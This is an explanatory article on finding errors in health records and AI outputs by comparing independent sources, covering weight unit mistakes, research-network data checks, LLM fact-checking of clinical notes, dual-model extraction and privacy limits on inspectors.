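Showing radiologists the AI's result while they work, instead of checking afterwards, doesn't remove the discrepancies. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could consult an AI if they wished still missed 57 of 567 fractures that it had found, and found 37 that it had missed. False alarms also cause problems during live use. Many patients at the Melbourne trauma centre were having repeat scans of bleeds that their doctors already knew about, and the AI kept flagging these bleeds. Of 26 radiologists who answered a survey there, nine did not use the AI at all.

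Checking afterwards helps patients only if it happens soon enough. In the German study, clinicians judged that detecting 16 of the 29 bleeds that radiologists had missed would have changed the patient's care, usually through one to three days of observation. The review came more than seven months later, and the hospital called back only one patient. Of the 29 misses, 25 had happened outside regular working hours (at weekends, or between 4:31 pm and 7:30 am on weekdays). A comparison that ran as soon as the radiologist signed the report would therefore be most useful at those times, when a specialist is least likely to be available to review flagged scans.

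## How does comparing sources reveal errors in health data?

An AI system can calculate correctly and still suggest a dangerous dose if the patient's record contains the wrong weight. An expert can look at a scan again when an AI and a radiologist disagree about it, but a recorded weight has no original to check, and the patient may have gone home before anyone doubts it. An inspector therefore needs another record of the same fact, preferably from a different person, device or organisation.

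### Where errors enter a record

Errors can enter at every stage between the hospital scale and an AI system that suggests doses, starting with data entry. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, analysed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania health facilities. In 300 of the reports, staff had confused pounds with kilograms.

Software that attaches standard codes to tests and diagnoses can attach the wrong one. For example, laboratories report glucose either by mass or by number of molecules, and each measurement has its own code. If a result has the code for mass but a unit that counts molecules, the code or the unit must be wrong.

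A patient's information may also be split between duplicate records or confused with someone else's. About 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, mostly because of mistakes at registration, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026). An AI system that reads only one of a patient's two records may miss an allergy listed in the other. Mixing up two patients can be worse. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a patient in cardiac arrest who died because staff opened another patient's record, saw a "do not resuscitate" order, and did not try to revive them.

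Corrections made in one system can fail to reach another. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a pharmacy calculated a drip of heparin, a blood thinner, using a weight of 82 kg for a patient who weighed 68 kg, so the hourly dose was 21% too high. The hospital's health record did not pass new weights to the pharmacy's software, so a nurse telephoned with the new weight.

Finally, clinicians copy text from old notes into new ones. Even if someone later corrects a mistake, the earlier copies remain in the record, where an AI system that summarises the patient's history can find them.

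### A weight in the wrong unit

Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg, which is 154 pounds. A nurse reads the scale in pounds and types 154 into a field meant for kilograms. At 5 mg per kg, an AI dosing tool then suggests 770 mg instead of 350 mg.

If a weight of 154 pounds is recorded as 154 kg, a range check, which rejects impossible values, won't catch the mistake, because some people do weigh 154 kg. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index*, which used data from the US research programme All of Us, excluded weights below 24.9 kg or above 453.6 kg. With limits this wide, the same mistake would pass for any adult who weighs less than about 206 kg.

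A similar error harmed a patient in Pennsylvania. A physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who needed the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. The pharmacy calculated the dose from that weight, and the nurses used the same weight to verify it. By the time somebody noticed, the patient had received about 81 mg instead of 65 mg. The patient then bled and needed a breathing tube. The planned total was 90 mg, the usual maximum for alteplase in stroke. At the rate per kilogram that gives the correct 65 mg dose, a 160 kg patient would have needed 144 mg, so a fixed limit may have prevented a larger overdose.

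The nurses' check failed because it relied on the same wrong weight. In another case that Bailey and colleagues describe, an emergency nurse weighed a patient twice on the same scale and got 62 kg both times. A ward nurse using a different scale got 72.2 kg. The emergency nurse then weighed herself and found that her scale was wrong by 10 kg.

A second computer system may have copied the first one's error. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a case discussion from a US government patient-safety site, describes a 17-month-old child whose weight was wrongly recorded as 25 kg. The pharmacy had probably received the same figure electronically, but the child's mother caught the mistake.

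Earlier weights from the same patient are a better check. One rule in the All of Us study discards a weight if two conditions hold:

- the person's weights span more than 22.7 kg
- the weight's distance from their average is more than 70% of that span

Weights of 69, 70, 71 and 154 kg have an average of 91 kg and a span of 85 kg. The last weight is 63 kg from the average, or 74% of the span, so the rule discards it. With only two weights, 70 and 154 kg, each is half the span from the average, so the rule keeps both and someone has to weigh the patient again.

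Hospitals can make such comparisons while the patient is still there. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a hospital that replaced all its scales with metric-only ones after a patient was seriously harmed, but errors continued. The hospital then added two alerts to its health record, one for a new weight that differs greatly from earlier ones and one for a height and weight that imply an extreme body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). For a person 1.75 metres tall, entering pounds as kilograms would raise the calculated BMI from 23 to 50.

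Comparing height with weight can also expose other faults. In primary care records from Alberta, *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* found women's weights ranging from 1.8 to 477 kg. On a graph of height against weight, some outlying points suggested that staff had typed the height into the weight field.

Serious harm from these errors seems uncommon. Only 11 of the 1,291 Pennsylvania reports involved harm to a patient, but these reports include only errors that somebody noticed and reported. *Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics* (Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril, 2017) found that weight errors rarely led to dosing errors in children.

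### Comparing hospitals with one another

If a hospital's software records every weight in pounds but labels it as kilograms, each patient's weights will be consistent, so comparing them won't reveal the error. But if the hospital's median adult weight is 176 kg and the median at similar hospitals is 80 kg, the ratio of 2.2 suggests the cause, since a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. Comparing medians is much less effective for finding occasional mistakes, because if only 5% of the weights were in pounds, the median would typically rise by a kilogram or so.

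Research networks routinely compare data from different hospitals because they need to combine it. The US National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) collects individual patients' records in one secure database. *Synergies between centralized and federated approaches to data quality* (Pfaff, Girvin et al., 2021) describes N3C's checks on data from 56 sites with 6.4 million patients. Software and specialists checked, among other things, whether each site used valid codes, whether visits ended after they began, and whether the mix of inpatient and outpatient visits resembled that of similar sites. The sites had checked their own data before submitting it, but data from 37 of the 56 still had faults.

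| Fault | Sites, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Missing or misused standard codes | 13 |
| Blank or non-standard COVID test results | 11 |
| Required fields missing or wrongly filled in | 9 |
| Implausible mix of visit types | 7 |
| Many inpatient stays without a valid end date | 5 |
| Implausible demographics, such as only male patients | 2 |

One site had coded test results as "Not", presumably meaning negative. At another, the table of deaths included every patient, with a blank date for those still alive. An analyst who didn't check for blank dates would have counted every patient as dead. Researchers using the pooled data also noticed a wrong unit when they compared the recorded BMI with the BMI they calculated from height and weight.

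All 37 sites improved after receiving feedback, but the count included only faults that a site had fixed, and it left out sites whose data N3C had not yet accepted. Some improvements also didn't last. A site's mix of visit types could get worse again in a later submission, so Pfaff and colleagues recommend repeating the checks.

Data can differ between hospitals without being wrong. Some N3C sites record a hospital stay as one visit, while others split it into smaller visits, sometimes hundreds, for scans, infusions and consultations. Each method may follow the site's own rules, but an AI system that used the number of visits as a sign of serious illness would rate similar patients differently.

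N3C also uses comparison to work out missing units. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues, in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* (2022), report that 41% of contributors' records lacked units. If a site had given no units at all for a test, they compared its values with the pooled values from every site, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

distance = the largest gap, at any value *x*, between the share of the site's results at or below *x* and the share of pooled results at or below *x*

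Suppose 98% of the pooled weights are at or below 120, but only 10% of one hospital's are, a gap of 88 percentage points. If dividing the hospital's figures by 2.2 almost closes the gap, its staff probably recorded weights in pounds. Bradwell and colleagues assigned units to 78.2% of the records that lacked them. The method requires care with unusual hospitals, because a children's hospital, for example, will have low weights that are correct.

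Comparison can also reveal that records were lost in transit. Hong, Laraway and colleagues explain in *Data Life Cycle* that each site tells N3C how many rows it is sending, and software raises an alert if a different number arrives. This would catch a broken transfer, but not a record that the site left out before counting.

A company can apply similar methods to data it has bought or collected. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, 2026) describes software that checked 6.34 billion laboratory results at ConcertAI, an American health-data company, and corrected faulty codes and units. If a glucose result reads 100 grams per decilitre, either the unit should be milligrams per decilitre or the number needs multiplying by 1,000 to convert it to milligrams. Only the first gives a plausible glucose level, so the software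 changes the unit.

The share of records with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. However, a record counted as correct if it satisfied the company's own table of units and plausible ranges, and the company had based those ranges on the same data. A plausible result that belonged to the wrong patient would still count as correct.

### Thousands of automatic checks

Each member of Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network, converts its database to a common format and runs a free program, the Data Quality Dashboard, on its own computers. *Increasing trust in real-world evidence through evaluation of observational data quality* (Blacketer, Defalco and colleagues, 2021) explains how 20 general questions become more than 3,300 checks. One question is how many patients have no entry in a given table, and applying it to 15 tables produces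 15 checks. Other questions cover formatting, unmatched codes and implausible values, such as a visit that ends before it starts.

Blacketer and colleagues tested the program on insurance claims from Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. It ran 3,124 checks in about seven hours, and only 30 failed. But the 99% pass rate was a poor measure of how complete the data were. About 19% of procedure records had no matching standard code, largely because Medicaid covers dental care and nobody had included the dental codes in the conversion. A researcher studying dental treatment would have found almost none in the converted data.

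Members can also change the threshold at which a check fails, sometimes with good reason. A maternity hospital's database, for example, should contain hardly any men. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* reports that European partners typically ran the dashboard three times, first with the default thresholds and later with adjusted ones. An outside inspector should ask for the results under both sets of thresholds, because a site can make a failed check pass by raising its threshold.

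### Insurance claims and patients as a second source

All these checks can miss care that a hospital never recorded. N3C therefore links some of its patients' records to claims from the US agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. The claims can show visits to pharmacies and outside clinics, and equipment for home use. If a patient regularly collects insulin but the hospital record doesn't mention diabetes, an inspector has good reason to suspect an omission.

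A drug that appears in the hospital record but not in the claims is harder to interpret, because the patient may have paid cash or never collected it. Claims also usually lack test results, so they can show that a blood test took place but not whether the hospital recorded the right value. A disease registry or a pharmacy's medication list could fill some of these gaps.

Before comparing two sources, the inspector must be sure they describe the same person. To avoid sharing names, the organisations can convert identifying details into codes and match those. A misspelt name may prevent a match, and a false match will produce a long list of discrepancies because the records describe different people. Checking sex and year of birth first would catch some false matches.

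Patients can also check their own records. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* reports a survey in which 79 of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, including wrong diagnoses, measurements and medicines. Patients are more likely to notice a drug they have never taken than a laboratory result in the wrong unit.

### Checking an AI-written note against the record

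Language models can now make this kind of comparison with free text. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that checks a note about a patient against the patient's other notes:

1. A language model splits the note into short claims, such as "The patient has a history of lung disease".
2. It splits the patient's other notes into facts in the same way, and a database stores them.
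3. For each claim, search software retrieves the most relevant facts. The best versions retrieved 50.
4. The language model labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In one example, an AI-written summary said that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes said that the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim as not supported.

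The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them short claims and others whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority label became the reference answer, and 478 statements on which the clinicians had disagreed received further review. The labelling took the clinicians a total of 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per statement for each clinician. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims.

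| AI-written summaries | VeriFact's agreement with the reference answers | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The table doesn't quite show this, because the reference answers came from a majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes. Comparing each clinician with the majority would have been a fairer test, and would probably have given the clinicians higher scores.

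Overall agreement among clinicians was high, but it was only 31% to 34% for statements in the AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled as not supported. These statements matter most to an inspector, and the low agreement means that some of the reference answers for suspected errors are also doubtful.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, which often included information from conversations or from notes outside the dataset. Even when the researchers combined "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label, it agreed with the reference answers about 79% of the time. An AI scribe's note would cause the same difficulty. Several scribes in the Ontario tests invented findings, but without the recording of the conversation, VeriFact could not reliably distinguish an invented finding from a real one that was not yet in the patient's record.

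VeriFact also can't detect omissions, and it treats the existing record as true. If an earlier note gives the patient's weight as 154 kg, a new note with the same weight will count as supported even if that weight is wrong. The researchers used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the AI summaries, extract the claims and judge them, so an error at one stage could recur at another. A hospital could use a different model as the judge, but the evidence on shared errors suggests this would help only somewhat.

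### Two models reading the same documents

Hospitals and researchers also use language models to turn documents into tables, for example by finding the size of a tumour in a report. In double extraction, two models fill in the same table independently, and a person settles the differences.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026) compared the data that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted from eight orthopaedic research papers. The models gave the same response in 342 of 384 fields, so a reviewer would have had to settle the other 42, or 11%. Both were fully correct in 315 fields, about 92% of those where they agreed. The other 27 matching responses were only partly correct, and a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed them. The share of fields that both models got fully right ranged from 60% to 90% across the papers.

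*Beyond human gold standards* tested combinations of models on research abstracts. Accuracy approached 100% as more models had to agree, but this left more abstracts for people to review.

How much review the answers need also depends on the type of question. *From API to Action* (2026) compared four models on reports of brain-stimulation trials for Parkinson's disease. The models agreed on more than 99% of yes-or-no items but gave identical descriptions of the stimulated area only 48.6% of the time. Much of that disagreement was about wording, so sending every mismatch to an expert would waste time.

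Data is probably harder to extract from patient charts than from published papers, because charts contain abbreviations, copied passages and contradictory entries. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on real clinical reports, using the hospital's own computers so the reports did not have to go to an outside company. Two people independently extracted the same data, and a senior oncologist settled their differences to produce the reference answers. When the best model disagreed with a reference answer, two senior oncologists reviewed the case without knowing which answer came from the model.

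That extra review is worthwhile because people make many extraction errors. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review in which a single human reader typically made errors in 15% to more than 40% of extractions. A second reader reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. When a model's answer differs from the human reference answer, the inspector shouldn't assume the model is wrong.

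### Inspecting records without exposing patients

An outside inspector needs a legal basis to see patients' data. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals share a "limited data set" for research without patients' consent if the recipient signs a data use agreement. This set omits names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and ZIP codes. HIPAA does not restrict data that meet its Safe Harbor standard, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier. Hospitals may also give identifiable records to auditors they hire under a suitable contract and to government agencies that oversee health care.

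In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, scientific research, or the public interest in safe health care and medical devices. The last two exceptions need a basis in EU or national law, so an inspector may face different rules in each country. The GDPR usually still applies when names are replaced with codes if someone can reverse the process. The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will create a system of permits for using health data, including for testing AI systems. Most of its rules on such uses are due to apply from March 2029.

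An inspector can leave the data at the hospital and send a program that returns only summary figures. PCORnet, an American research network, checks data quality this way, according to *Optimizing data integration in trials that use EHR data*. If a hospital had recorded most weights in pounds but labeled them as kilograms, the summary might show a median weight of 176 kg, but it would not reveal the same error in a few patients. The inspector could ask each hospital to count patients with two weights that differ by a factor of about 2.2, but would have to anticipate that error. The inspector must also trust the hospital to run the program on all its records.

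Approved researchers can examine individual records inside N3C's secure system but cannot freely take data out. *Associations between COVID-19 therapies and outcomes in rural and urban America* describes a study that used the limited data set without patients' consent, after ethics approval and under N3C's rules on reviewing downloads. All of Us, which has a similar system, bars researchers from disclosing results for groups of fewer than 20 people, as *Geographic Variation in Obesity at the State Level* notes. An inspector who found 12 patients there with a dangerous dosing error could not publish that number.

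Some privacy measures remove the evidence an inspector needs. In its more heavily protected data, N3C shifts each patient's dates by up to 180 days in either direction. The time between a patient's visits stays the same, but errors that began on the day of a software update would appear to be spread over almost a year. According to Hong and colleagues, N3C also removes codes for "never events", such as surgery on the wrong body part or death from a medication error. This protects patients whose cases might be recognisable, but an inspector can't use those codes to find the most serious mistakes. Privacy measures can also create errors. Pfaff and colleagues found two sites that had shifted dates inconsistently, which produced impossible sequences of events.

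An inspector can create a simulated patient who weighs 70 kg, enter the weight in pounds, and trace it through the hospital's systems to the AI dosing tool. Nobody's privacy is at risk, and the inspector knows the correct weight. The test would show whether the software converts the unit correctly, but not how often nurses choose the wrong unit.

Clinical notes can contain names anywhere, so an inspector or hospital may run several name-removal tools and delete whatever any of them finds. Suppose the notes contain 10,000 names, and one tool misses 2% and another 3%. If their errors are independent, about 6 names will get past both. If both rely on similar lists of common names, they may miss many of the same rare ones. Someone authorised to see the original notes should therefore check a sample of the text that neither tool changed.

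Using more tools also removes more text that isn't identifying. A tool might delete "Parkinson" from the name of the disease, and an AI system reading the edited note could then miss the diagnosis. Similarly, in Chung and colleagues' public dataset, the markers that replaced identifying details sometimes obscured the meaning and led to wrong labels. An inspector who sees only the edited notes may blame the AI system for an error that the privacy software caused.
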